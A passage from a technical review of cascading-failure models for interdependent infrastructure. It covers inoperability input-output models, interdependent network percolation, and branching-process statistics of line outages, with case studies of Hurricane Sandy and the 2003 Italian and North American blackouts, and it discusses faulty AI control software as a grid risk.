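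The restoration times are often guesses. *Modeling interdependencies of critical infrastructures after hurricane Sandy* (Cimellaro, Crupi and colleagues, 2019) uses real data on how many customers lost power, but its recovery time and final inoperability are assumptions based on city reports and earlier papers. It also assumes an exponential recovery, fast at first and slower toward the end, because the region was rich in resources.

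### Coefficients that change with severity

With a fixed coefficient, a half-failed supplier does exactly half the damage of a fully failed one. This does not hold when the system it supplies has backup equipment. A phone network, for example, may keep running on backup power through a small shortage but stop almost completely in a general blackout. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues therefore let each coefficient depend on how badly the supplier has failed.

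They divide the supplier's inoperability into ranges, simulate 1,000 random disruptions, and count how often the dependent system falls in each of its own ranges. The coefficient is the average outcome, counting each range at its upper limit. In their example, when the supplier has lost between 20% and 60% of its output, the dependent system falls in ranges with upper limits of 0.3, 0.8 and 1, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The coefficient is 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.65.

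They then apply the method to a power network and a water network. The power network, a standard engineering test system, has seven suppliers and 50 points of demand. The water network has one treatment plant and 84 points of demand. The pumps and the treatment plant need electricity, and the power plants need cooling water, which each one gets from two separate points.

| Direct loss of power | Water's inoperability, fixed coefficient | Water's inoperability, severity-dependent coefficient |
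|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The fixed coefficient, 0.93, comes from the most severe outages. At a 50% power loss, it gives a water network loss of 0.47 (0.93 × 0.5), while the severity-dependent coefficient, which falls to 0.37, gives 0.19 (0.37 × 0.5). The difference is probably smaller than the table suggests, because 0.37 was constructed as an estimate of the water network's loss when power is in that range. Multiplying it by 0.5 appears to discount for the partial outage twice. Without the second discount, the comparison would be 0.47 against 0.37.

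The table also follows the failure only from power to water, but the coefficient from water back to power is 0.99. With both fixed coefficients in the static equation and a 50% direct loss of power, power's inoperability would be 0.5 / (1 − 0.93 × 0.99), or about 6.3, a loss of 630%. Coefficients estimated from the worst outages therefore can't go into the standard equation unchanged.

The simulations are more useful for finding weak points, such as the treatment plant, whose failure alone could stop the whole water network. With a backup generator there, an 80% power loss would initially disable 45% of the water supply instead of 75%. Backup reservoirs at the three largest power plants would cut the effect of an 80% water loss on power from 0.78 to 0.24. These results are for test networks, and Clavijo Mesa and colleagues do not compare them with a real outage.

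### Hurricane Sandy and other blackouts

Hurricane Sandy struck the New York area in October 2012 and caused the kind of cascading failure these models are meant to estimate. Power cuts stopped refineries, pipelines and filling stations. For three days, every fuel terminal in the metropolitan area was out of service, and fuel shortages then delayed the crews who were restoring power.

Cimellaro and colleagues modeled this with the demand-based version. They combined two tables from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, one listing the goods and services each industry makes and the other listing those it uses, and adjusted the result to the region. The equation produced losses outside the damaged sector that they called "extremely low", too low to be realistic percentages, so they rescaled these losses in proportion to the damaged sector's loss. After rescaling, a loss in utilities causes a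 loss 59% as large in liquid fuel and 16% as large in transport. A loss in liquid fuel causes a loss 13% as large in utilities, and a loss in transport causes one 9% as large in utilities.

The rescaling makes the losses in all the other sectors add up to the original loss, so the 59% is liquid fuel's share of the total knock-on loss and doesn't measure how large that total was. Cimellaro and colleagues explain the 59% by pumps and refineries that had no electricity. The ranking fits what happened in New York, but in a demand-based model the 59% reflects a different mechanism, in which fuel producers lose power companies as customers.

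*Integrating household survey with inoperability input–output model of critical infrastructure systems* (2023) used survey answers from 427 New Jersey residents who had lived through the storm to estimate how much of each service failed and for how long. It used these estimates as the initial disturbance in a model with 71 sectors. The study estimated a loss of $36 billion for the state, which it describes as consistent with published estimates. Agreement on the total is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether the model divided the loss correctly among the sectors.

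In *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, Sprintson and Oughton (2025) applied three input-output models to three US power outages. They measured each outage by households affected, electricity not delivered and the loss of night-time light in satellite images. For the blackouts after Hurricane Ian in 2022, the inoperability model gave indirect losses in the United States of $29 million to $109 million. A "critical input" model, which assumes that every sector loses the same percentage of output as the electricity sector, gave $3.8 billion to $14.1 billion.

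The two results differ by a factor of about 130 for the same storm and data. The inoperability model counts only the effect on the power industry's suppliers, while the critical-input model assumes that industries that use electricity stop and have no generators. The true figure presumably lies between the two. The choice of outage data changed the inoperability results by a factor of only under four.

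Using an inoperability model, Sprintson and Oughton estimate losses from the 2021 Texas blackouts at $45 million to $130 million. They compare this range with other estimates, including $664 million from an earlier study that also used an inoperability model. The two studies' results differ by a factor of at least five, and neither is a measurement of what businesses lost, so the comparison cannot establish which is more accurate.

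### Supply shocks, substitution and impossible losses

A blackout or a flood mainly reduces what an industry can supply. The demand-based model can only start from customers buying less, so an analyst has to convert lost production into an "equivalent" fall in final demand, and often no such fall exists. Mining, for example, sells almost nothing to final buyers. Even if those buyers stopped buying mining products, the model would show only a small loss of mining output, so it can't represent the closure of half the mines.

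An analyst who ignores this limit can get impossible losses. In the invented economy, final buyers take 95% of power's output and 80% of communications' output, so c* can't exceed 0.95 and 0.8. Entering those maximum values gives an inoperability of exactly 1 for both industries, as it should. An analyst who assumes that total destruction means c* = 1 for both gets losses of 106% and 121%. The excess comes from counting sales between the two industries twice, once in the direct loss and again in the knock-on loss that the equation adds. Smaller shocks can contain the same error but give plausible results, such as losses of 53% and 61% when c* is 0.5 for both industries.

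The fixed ratios also rule out substitution. When a factory stops, its customers look for another supplier, perhaps in another region. The model leaves out that supplier's gain and so overstates the net loss. Sprintson and Oughton cite earlier work in which static models of this kind overestimated losses by as much as 41%. Where no substitute exists, the model understates the loss, because a cheap component that nobody else makes can stop production worth many times its price. Inoperability rankings are mainly used to decide which sectors to protect first, and these errors can put the wrong sectors at the top.

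*Supply- and Output-Side Extensions* tries to fix the model by adding versions that start from lost inputs or lost output. In its case study of Virginia, the ranking of affected sectors depended on the kind of shock. An analyst must therefore decide what kind of shock an event is before ranking the sectors, but a cyberattack that both stops production and frightens customers is more than one kind.

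### The case for the model, and its alternatives

Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input--Output Model*, argue that the inoperability model is a straightforward, though potentially very relevant, application of Leontief's model. The algebra supports this for the demand-based version. If final demand for power falls by $10 billion in the invented economy, Leontief's original equation gives output losses of $10.1 billion for power and $1.01 billion for communications. Dividing by planned output gives 10.1% and 2.02%, exactly the inoperabilities from the newer equation. The model therefore benefits from economists' long experience with input-output tables but also shares all the known weaknesses of those tables.

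Its developers see that inheritance as an advantage. In *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors. I*, Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues (2005) point out that the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the data, that an analyst can run the model for the whole country or one region, and that the results help identify which sectors most need to keep working during a recovery. The model also takes little computing power and is transparent. Anyone can check the two-system example by hand, which is not possible with most simulations.

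*Return of the inoperability* (2019) answers the criticism from input-output researchers by separating the concept of inoperability from the model. It keeps the concept as a measure of disruption and proposes a new role for it. This separation is reasonable because inoperability, the share of planned output lost, is useful however an analyst calculates it.

Dietzenbacher and Miller propose two less standard input-output methods as alternatives. Economists also use computable general equilibrium models, in which buyers and sellers respond to changing prices. Cimellaro and colleagues note that these models are more flexible than input-output models but need more computing. They add that analysts often suspect that general equilibrium models underestimate disaster losses and that input-output models overestimate them.

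Some newer models keep the input-output table but relax some of its fixed ratios. *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* (2026) treats trade as a network of flows with limited capacities. An industry still needs a fixed amount of gas per unit of output, but gas from one country can replace gas from another. The model represents a disturbance as a cut in the capacity of particular flows, so it starts from lost supply. The inoperability model also no longer stands out for ease of use, since *Assessing the Macroeconomic Impacts of Disasters* (2025), which updates a multi-regional model for disaster analysis, comes with public code and data.

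### AI failures that last hours and hit particular firms

An inoperability model does not represent the cause of a failure. An AI agent's mistake enters as a number in c, and any effect on repairs enters through K. For a long outage across a whole sector, such as a week without a fifth of a country's communications, the physical version can give a rough first estimate of which other sectors to worry about, if its coefficients have been estimated carefully. Sprintson and Oughton cite a review that found input-output models more accurate for outages lasting several days.

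Most of the AI-related failures described so far would be shorter and narrower. Suppose a faulty AI system stops a company that handles 30% of a country's card payments for six hours. The payments sector loses 0.3 × 6/24, or 7.5%, of that day's output. The model would give the same result if every payment company stopped for an hour and 48 minutes. In reality, shops that use only the failed company can't take cards for six hours, while shops with a second provider may hardly notice. Some customers will also come back the next day and buy what they wanted, which recovers part of the loss.

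The dynamic version handles short failures badly for another reason. K multiplies the whole bracket in its equation, so it sets how fast a failure arrives as well as how fast it ends. In the two-system example, if system 2 stopped completely while system 1 was working normally, system 1 would lose only 0.33 × 0.6, or about 20%, of its output in the first day, because its repairs are slow. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues avoid this by starting from the static result, but then every loss is immediate, and the model ignores the delay a battery or fuel tank would provide unless the modeler adds inventories.

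A fault in an AI model that several sectors share can be entered as several direct losses in c. But the standard equation is linear, so it always calculates the effect of two simultaneous failures as the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a bank has two data providers and loses 5% of its output when either one fails, because the other takes over most of the work. If both fail together, the bank has no data and stops operating, but the equation gives a loss of only 10%. Severity-dependent coefficients do not correct this, because each depends on the condition of only one supplier. A correct model has to include the bank's individual connections and a rule that the bank stops when none of them works.

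## Network models of power and communications that depend on each other

Network models represent each facility separately, so they can include the individual connections that input-output models leave out. The best-known model of two interdependent networks implies that coupling a power grid to a communication network makes both far more fragile. Later simulations showed the opposite for most designs, because the simulations let the communication network help control the grid.

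### Nodes, links and the giant component

A node is a facility, such as a substation or a router, and a link is a connection between two nodes, such as a power line or a data cable. A node's degree is its number of links. Each link has two ends, so the average degree is twice the number of links divided by the number of nodes. *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008) maps Italy's main transmission grid as 310 nodes and 361 links, an average degree of 2.3.

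When nodes fail, a network breaks into fragments. If one fragment still contains a substantial share of all the nodes, it is called the giant component. Simple network models count only the nodes in the giant component as working, on the assumption that small fragments can't function alone.

The usual test case is a random network, whose nodes are linked at random. A large random network has a giant component only if its average degree is above 1. If a share p of the nodes survives a random failure, each survivor keeps on average a share p of its links. The giant component therefore remains as long as p times the original average degree is above 1. With an average degree of 4, the threshold is p = 0.25, so the network loses its giant component only after 75% of its nodes fail.

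### The cascade step by step

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, paired two networks of equal size. Every power node has one partner in the communication network, and if either partner stops, so does the other. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Remove a random share of the power nodes.
2. Remove their partners in the communication network.
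3. Remove every power node that is now outside the power network's giant component, along with its partner.
4. Do the same in the communication network, which has different links and so breaks in different places.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until neither network loses any more nodes.

For two interdependent random networks with the same average degree k, a giant component survives only if the share of nodes left after the first removal is above 2.4554/k. With an average degree of 4, the threshold is 0.61, so losing about 39% of the nodes eliminates the giant component. Either network alone would keep its giant component until it lost 75% of its nodes.

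The table shows the results of the model's equations for two initial failures, one just below the threshold and one just above it. Each stage removes the fragments of one network and their partners in the other.

| Stage | Nodes still working after a 35% initial loss | Nodes still working after a 40% initial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Initial removal | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 4 | 47% | 36% |
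| 8 | 46% | 30% |
| 12 | 46% | 22% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

In the model, increasing the initial loss by five percentage points destroys the whole system instead of leaving almost half of it. When the whole system fails, the decline slows partway through before speeding up again. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) suggests that operators could use such a plateau to stop a cascade with few resources. However, the model doesn't assign durations to its stages, so operators can't use it to determine whether the plateau would last seconds or hours.

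### Why the collapse is abrupt, and why hubs stop helping

Let W be the share of the original nodes that still work at the end. For random networks, the equations reduce to:

- one network: W = p(1 − e^(−kW))
- two coupled networks: W = p(1 − e^(−kW))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working part of its network. The coupled version squares it because the node's partner must also have one.

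When W is small, the bracket is roughly kW. In a single network, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to W, and the giant component shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls. In the coupled pair, halving W cuts the right-hand side to a quarter, so a small working part can't survive. At the threshold, W is still 1.2564/k, or 31% of the nodes when the average degree is 4, and any further loss drops it to zero. The threshold is less sharp in networks of a few hundred nodes, because some random failures near it cause a collapse and others of the same size don't.

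Hubs, the nodes with exceptionally many links, hold a single network together when failures are random, because those failures mostly hit ordinary nodes. In the coupled model, however, a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links. That partner is easily cut off, and the hub then fails too. If the average degree stays the same, more hubs also mean more nodes with few links.

In the preprint of the same paper, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) describe a pair of networks with many hubs and an average degree of about 3.6. The pair collapses after losing 25% of its nodes, compared with 31% under the formula for random networks with the same average degree.

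None of these percentages is an estimate for a real grid. Under the formula, a random pair of networks needs an average degree above 2.4554 to have a giant component even before anything fails, and the Italian grid's average degree is 2.3. Real grids work because engineers place the links deliberately. Valdez and colleagues, who include two of the model's original developers, caution that such models show possible mechanisms and do not make precise predictions for a particular system.

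### The 2003 Italian blackout

Buldyrev and colleagues introduce their model with the blackout that hit most of Italy on September 28, 2003. In their account, the shutdown of power stations disabled internet nodes, whose loss then shut down more power stations. Parandehgheibi and Modiano (2013) repeat the account in *Robustness of Interdependent Networks*, and Valdez and colleagues give a similar one.

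The official investigation describes a different sequence. UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), from the association of continental European grid operators, gives these times:

- 03:01: A heavily loaded Swiss power line arced to a tree and disconnected. Attempts to reconnect it failed, and a neighboring line became overloaded. That line could carry the extra load for only about 15 minutes.
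- 03:11: Swiss coordinators phoned the Italian control center in Rome and asked it to reduce imports by 300 megawatts.
- 03:21: Italy had made the reduction, but it was too small to remove the overload.
- 03:25: The second line also arced to a tree. Within about 12 seconds, the remaining lines disconnected and cut Italy off from the European grid.
- 03:28: The Italian grid collapsed.

Italy lost about 6,600 megawatts in the separation, nearly a quarter of its supply. Automatic systems cut demand, but 21 of the 50 large thermal generating units disconnected early, mainly because voltage had collapsed during the separation. Berizzi (2004), in *The Italian 2003 blackout*, also blames the sudden loss of synchronism with the rest of Europe and automatic cuts in demand that were too small.

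UCTE identifies four root causes: the failure to reconnect the first line, the operators' lack of urgency, electrical instability in Italy and possibly inadequate tree cutting. It does not list a failed communication network. The phone line worked, but the two sides disagree about what was said. The Swiss coordinators say they told Rome about the lost power line, while the Italian operator says the Swiss asked only for the reduction.

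Communication networks did fail three hours after the collapse. At 06:31, a telecommunications outage cut the Rome control center off from data on the areas around Florence and northern Rome. At 08:50 it lost data on Naples and Palermo too, and some of the data did not return until 13:17. Crews had to go to important substations to operate switches. UCTE says the first loss of data had little effect on restoration time, but that the later one further complicated work in the center and south. The last customers got power back after more than 18 hours.

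Rosato and colleagues, whom Buldyrev and colleagues cite for the Italian case, also describe the damage from communication failures as occurring while power is being restored. Their simulation models only how the power grid affects the internet backbone serving Italian research institutions, not the reverse. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, point out that making a blackout longer is different from spreading it over a wider area.

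The evidence from Italy therefore indicates that the interdependency between power and communications slowed recovery, but not that failures cascaded back and forth between the two networks and enlarged the blackout. If a backtest of the 2010 model reproduced a nationwide collapse, it would do so through the wrong mechanism.

### A communication network that helps control the grid

Korkali and colleagues compared the 2010 model with three more detailed ones, using a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. They made the communication network by copying the grid and randomly rewiring 10% of the links, because real control networks tend to follow the layout of the equipment they monitor. The coupling strength, q, is the share of power nodes connected to the communication network. At each setting they ran 1,000 simulations, each starting with a random failure. In the main comparison, that initial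 failure removed 5% of the nodes (about 119).

The topological version of the 2010 model tracks only which nodes still have connections, and doesn't model electricity or a control center. The three "smart grid" variants simulate power flow and add a control center that uses the communication network to manage the grid. Every simulated minute, the control center collects measurements from the nodes it can reach, calculates the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve overloaded lines, and sends the commands.

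| Model | When a power node loses supply | When a communication node fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topological | Its communication partner fails. | Its power partner fails. | More vulnerable |
| Vulnerable smart grid | Its communication partner fails. | Generation and demand there shut down at once. | More vulnerable |
| Intermediate smart grid | Its communication partner may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost. | The control center loses contact, but local automatic controls keep working. | Less vulnerable |
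| Ideal smart grid | Its communication partner keeps working on backup power. | This does not happen. | Less vulnerable |

In the ideal and intermediate variants, the grid became steadily more robust as q rose to full coupling. In the vulnerable variant and the topological model, it was most robust with no coupling. Korkali and colleagues regard the vulnerable variant as unrealistic, because engineers design control systems to avoid this kind of shutdown. In the 2014 preprint, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues report that even in this variant, coupling was only slightly detrimental when they measured the average share of demand served instead of the chance of serving at least half of it.

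Adding realistic electricity flows does not by itself explain the reversal. In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) tested coupled 500-node networks with no control center intervening. When they modeled only connections, the largest component stayed large until about half the nodes had failed. When they added power flows and overloads, no large component survived an initial failure of any size. The improvement that Korkali and colleagues found must therefore come from the control center.

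The simulations also complicate the finding about hubs. Of the five network shapes Korkali and colleagues tried, the one with many hubs was consistently the most robust, even with coupling. This is probably because their communication network is almost a copy of the grid, so most hubs have other hubs as partners, whereas Buldyrev and colleagues paired nodes at random.

These results favor coupling partly because the control center always chooses the best action available given the measurements it can obtain, and never sends a harmful command. Korkali and colleagues also did not compare the simulated outages with real ones, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

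### What decides whether coupling helps

Coupling a power grid to a communications network adds a way for failures to spread and may also add a way to stop them. It helps if the second effect is larger. Suppose that, without central control, each grid failure causes 0.8 further failures on average (the propagation factor). One initial failure then leads to an average of five failures in total, including the first (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5).

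A control system that stops half of the further failures lowers the factor to 0.4. But suppose the control system also needs power, and equipment shuts down when it loses its signal. If this adds 0.1 further failures per failure, the factor is 0.5 and the expected total is two. If it adds 0.5, the factor is 0.9 and the expected total is ten, twice as many as with no control system. These numbers are invented, but they show why a map of connections isn't enough to determine whether the control system increases or reduces failures. The topological model counts the failures that the control system adds but not the ones it prevents.

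A model's results can depend mainly on what it assumes happens when a substation loses its control signal. Parandehgheibi and Modiano assumed that the substation stops working, and applied their model to a map of the Italian power and communication networks. Disabling both networks completely required removing 13 nodes at once, but removing three routers in the northwest blacked out a third of the grid. If substations kept working under local control, as in the Idaho National Laboratory example, losing the three routers would not by itself cause a blackout.

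The control system can also disable itself by cutting power to its own communication network. When a grid is short of power, operators disconnect some customers to prevent a wider collapse. In simulations by Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, a simple version of this policy failed once the initial loss exceeded 10% of the network. It cut power to communication nodes, which left generators without control signals, and generators in the model stop when they lose those signals. A second policy also cut demand but kept power flowing to every communication node that could still function. It came close to the best possible result in many scenarios. In the test of the simple policy, the communication network used only 0.01% of total demand, so protecting its supply would have taken almost no power from other customers.

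### When AI software controls the equipment

If AI software took over the control center's work, an analyst would need to know what the equipment does when the AI stops and what it does when the AI is wrong. The simulations by Korkali and colleagues cover only the first case.

When the AI stops, the equipment might switch to local automatic controls, hold its last setting or shut down. Switching to local controls resembles the intermediate variant, in which the grid loses the AI's help but faces no new kind of failure. Holding the last setting is safe only until changing conditions make that setting wrong. Shutting down resembles the vulnerable variant, and if many sites use the same AI service, they would all shut down together.

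Shutting down is sometimes best for the equipment itself, since a damaged generator can take far longer to repair than a disconnected one takes to restart, but it leaves the rest of the grid with less power. During the Italian collapse, according to UCTE, five generators with a combined output of about 620 megawatts disconnected too early because their protective settings were too cautious. By the end, the grid was short of at least 1,900 megawatts. Those generators were responding to falling frequency, not a lost signal, but a rule that shuts equipment down when the AI stops sending signals would similarly remove supply when it is most needed.

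A wrong command is harder to contain than a lost signal, because the equipment still receives a signal that looks normal. *Influence of Different Coupling Modes on the Robustness of Smart Grid* (2018) gives an example in which a communication node fails under attack and sends an erroneous command that disables one power node. The load shifts and overloads five others, and the communication nodes then fail because they have lost power or their connections. Local backup controls that take over only when the signal disappears would not stop the erroneous command from disabling the first power node.

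More coupling also lets a wrong command reach more sites. An AI system connected to every substation can do the most to stop a cascade, but it can also start a failure at every substation. The risk grows with the number of decisions it makes. At one decision a minute, the rate in the simulated control center, it makes 525,600 a year. If one decision in a million is a harmful error, that means about one error every two years, most likely on an ordinary day when no cascade needed stopping. If the AI can act only when lines are already overloaded, it has far fewer chances to cause harm and keeps most of its value in an emergency.

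A modeler can test both kinds of failure by running the same grid model with the AI working, with it sending nothing, and with it sending a harmful command to every site it controls. The difference between the first two runs measures how much the grid relies on the AI. The third run estimates the upper range of damage from an error. Repeating it with local limits on which commands each site accepts shows how much protection those limits provide.

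## How blackouts spread through a power grid

Electricity takes every available path at once, with more of it flowing along the paths that oppose it less. When a line fails, its power shifts almost instantly to the remaining paths, without an operator choosing which ones. A line in another state may pick up much of the load, so the next failure can be far from the first. In network models, by contrast, a failure usually spreads from a node to its neighbors or its partner.

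Suppose three identical lines carry 300 megawatts (MW) from power plants to a city. Each carries 100 MW and has a limit of 140 MW. If one line fails, the other two must carry 150 MW each, so protective switches disconnect ("trip") both, and the city loses all 300 MW. Two lines can safely carry 280 MW, so cutting demand by 20 MW after the first failure, before the others tripped, would keep most of the city supplied. A model that only checks connections would not predict the blackout, because two working lines still connect the plants to the city after the first failure.

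### The linear power-flow simulation

A cascade simulation repeats this calculation for a whole grid. The usual shortcut is "DC power flow", a linear approximation in which the flow from node i to node j is

F_ij = (θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij

Here x_ij is the line's reactance, the main opposition to alternating current on a high-voltage line. The voltage angle θ measures how far a node's alternating voltage runs ahead of a reference point. If two lines join the same nodes, the one with half the reactance carries twice the power. At every node, the power flowing out minus the power flowing in must equal local generation minus local demand. This gives one linear equation per node, and a computer can solve thousands of them quickly.

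The simulation then runs as a loop:

1. Remove the lines that fail first.
2. If the grid has split into separate islands, cut generation or demand until each island balances.
3. Calculate the flow on every remaining line.
4. Remove the lines that are over their limits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no line is overloaded, then count the lines and the demand lost.

Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, simulate cascades by starting with two failed lines and then removing one overloaded line at a time. *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026) starts with wind damage. In its simulations, overloads removed another 8.6 lines on average, about 5% of those that survived the wind. When one particular line was among the first to fail, the average rose to 23.4.

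Such counts depend heavily on the line limits, and the wind study used relative thresholds instead of the utility's own ratings. In the three-line example, raising each limit by 8%, from 140 to 151 MW, changes the result from a total blackout to no blackout.

The linear model also leaves out several things that decide real cascades:

- Voltage. The model treats voltage as normal everywhere, so it can't reproduce an event such as the 2025 Iberian blackout, in which rising voltage disconnected generators.
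- Frequency. The model rebalances supply and demand at each step, whereas a real imbalance changes the grid's frequency and may trip generators before anyone can correct it.
- Protection settings. Real protective devices can trip a line that is below its limit.
- Operators. Nobody in the basic loop reduces demand or redirects power, even if an overloaded line would take 15 minutes to fail.

Leaving out operators makes simulated cascades too large, while the other three omissions can make them too small, and these errors won't necessarily cancel out.

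### How far line failures jump

Outage records avoid this problem because they include every way real lines fail. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) analyzes 14 years of automatic line outages at one North American utility. It counts outages less than an hour apart as one cascade and groups those within about a minute of each other into a single stage. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% stopped after the first stage.

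In the remaining cases, the same line failed again in the next stage 23% of the time, and a neighboring line failed 17% of the time. In the other 60%, the failure jumped farther. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of line, and an eighth covered more than 400. In the August 10, 1996 blackout in western North America, none of the first 18 lines to fail was a neighbor of the one before it.

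Some of these jumps are probably common-cause failures, such as a storm bringing down two distant lines within an hour, and others are probably coincidences. The utility had a new cascade about every 18 hours, so even if failures never spread, an unrelated outage would follow within an hour about 5% of the time, which is a sizable part of the 16% that appeared to spread.

### The branching process

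Ian Dobson and several co-authors use the same kind of record to fit a branching process, a model that counts failures without simulating electricity. Each outage produces a random number of further outages in the next stage, with the propagation factor as the average. If the factor is below 1 and stays constant, then

expected total failures = initial failures / (1 − propagation factor)

Two initial failures lead to an expected total of 4 if the factor is 0.5, and 20 if it is 0.9. Individual cascades vary widely around these averages. The model normally draws the number of further outages from a Poisson distribution, so with a factor of 0.9 there is a 17% chance (e^−1.8) that two initial failures cause no others. A few very long cascades bring the average up to 20.

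The model in Ren and Dobson's *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (2008) is meant to match the number of failures in each stage of a cascade, and doesn't identify which outage caused which. Ren and Dobson estimate the propagation factor by dividing the number of outages after the first stage by the total number of outages. For a system with about 200 lines, this gives 100/396, or about 0.25. They had to leave out about 260 outages from two days of electrical flashovers because the records lacked times, so the estimate may exclude the worst two days in nine years.

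Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, found an average of 0.29 in 8,864 outages at another utility. With that factor, one initial outage leads to a total of about 1.4. But the factor was not constant:

| Stage | Outages, all cascades combined | Outages per outage in the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6,254 | – |
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
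| 2 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 |
| Later stages | Fewer and fewer | About 0.75 |

Most cascades end early, so the 0.29 mainly describes the first stages. An outage in stage 4 leads to three more on average (1/(1 − 0.75) = 4, counting the original outage). Dobson and Carreras calculate that reducing propagation in a single early stage prevents more long cascades than reducing it in a single later stage.

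They also propose using the model to predict what would follow from any assumed set of initial outages. An analyst of AI failures would want such predictions, but the rising factor makes them risky. Suppose a faulty AI system trips 20 lines at once. A constant factor of 0.29 gives 28 lines in total, while 0.75 gives 80. The grid would start badly weakened, so the higher factor might apply from the beginning. Ordinary outages rarely start with so many lines, so records of them can't settle whether it would.

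The likely length of a cascade also depends on when it starts. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, fitted a curve in which the chance of a cascade having exactly k stages is proportional to about 1/k³. From this, the chance of ten or more stages is 0.5% overall, 1% in the late-afternoon peak, 3.7% during storms and 0.4% outside storms. An accident at a random time will usually happen in calm weather, but an attacker who waits for a storm makes a long cascade about nine times as likely.

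*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the method to more than one kind of failure, tracking line outages together with lost demand or isolated nodes. In principle, the same approach could count failures in power and communications, with one factor for spread from power to communications and another for the reverse, if someone collected records covering both.

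### Blackout sizes and the heavy tail

Very large blackouts are rare, but much less rare than a bell curve or an exponential distribution would imply. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* examines 646 North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. For large blackouts, the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size, so a blackout ten times as large is only ten times as rare. If sizes followed an exponential distribution, the chance of a blackout more than ten times the average size would be about 1 in 22,000.

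The paper concludes that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. But if α were exactly 1 and costs were proportional to size, blackouts of 100 to 1,000 MW would cost as much in total as those of 1,000 to 10,000 MW. The larger blackouts would cost more in total if they also lasted longer or cost more per megawatt. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) estimates that large blackouts in the western grid carry more risk than medium ones. It also finds that the average blackout size varies greatly from year to year.

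Averages can be nearly useless for local outages as well. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) studied five US distribution utilities, which deliver power over local lines. At one of them, the costliest tenth of events each cost at least $2.40 per customer served, and the costliest event on record cost $3,523. The estimates of α for the five utilities were 0.73, 0.75, 0.83, 1.00 and 1.47. If α is 1 or less, the mathematical average is infinite, so in practice each new record event can change the calculated average.

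Actual blackout costs have an upper limit, which Ahmad and Dobson set at the cost of a month-long blackout of the whole utility. This limit makes the average cost finite, but it is still very hard to estimate. For four of the utilities, estimating the average cost as precisely as the average logarithm of cost would take at least 100 times as many events. Ahmad and Dobson recommend reporting how often large events happen, along with α or the average logarithm of cost.

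*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues instead that the average blackout size is finite. It attributes values of α below 1 to fitting the curve to all blackouts, and argues that methods focused on the largest ones clearly indicate a finite average. One paper measures customers affected and the other measures the cost of local outages, so both could be right. The 2020 paper also traces the heavy tail to city sizes. If a failure isolates part of the grid, the number of people affected depends mostly on the largest city there, so a short cascade can cause an enormous blackout.

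Five years without a giant blackout after control rooms adopt AI would be only weak evidence that the risk hadn't risen. Counts of small cascades would reveal a change in risk sooner. Dobson estimates that about 1,000 cascades are enough to determine the chance of a long one to within a factor of 1.5, if the fitted curve still holds.

### The blackout of August 14, 2003

The largest blackout in North American history cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, with a combined demand of about 61,800 MW. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, in its final report of April 2004, traced the start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The main events were:

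- 13:31: A generator near Cleveland shut down, which left the area more dependent on power from elsewhere.
- 14:14: The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. Operators stopped receiving alarms, and nothing warned them that the alarms had stopped.
- 14:41 to 14:54: The main server running the alarm software failed, followed by its backup. Computer staff later restarted the main server but did not check with the operators that the alarms worked.
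- 15:05: A major line touched a tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its limit.
- 15:32: A second major line hit a tree at 88% of its limit.
- 15:41: A third did the same at 93%. Smaller lines nearby began to overload and fail.
- 16:05: Another major line, Sammis–Star, tripped because its protective relay mistook high current and low voltage for a short circuit.
- 16:13: The cascade had spread across the Northeast, and more than 500 generating units had shut down.

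FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the first tree contact and the loss of Sammis–Star. Neighboring grid operators phoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators believed their own screens. The regional coordinator could not correct them because its software for estimating the grid's state was also not working for most of the afternoon. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. That cut would have been 2.4% of the demand eventually lost.

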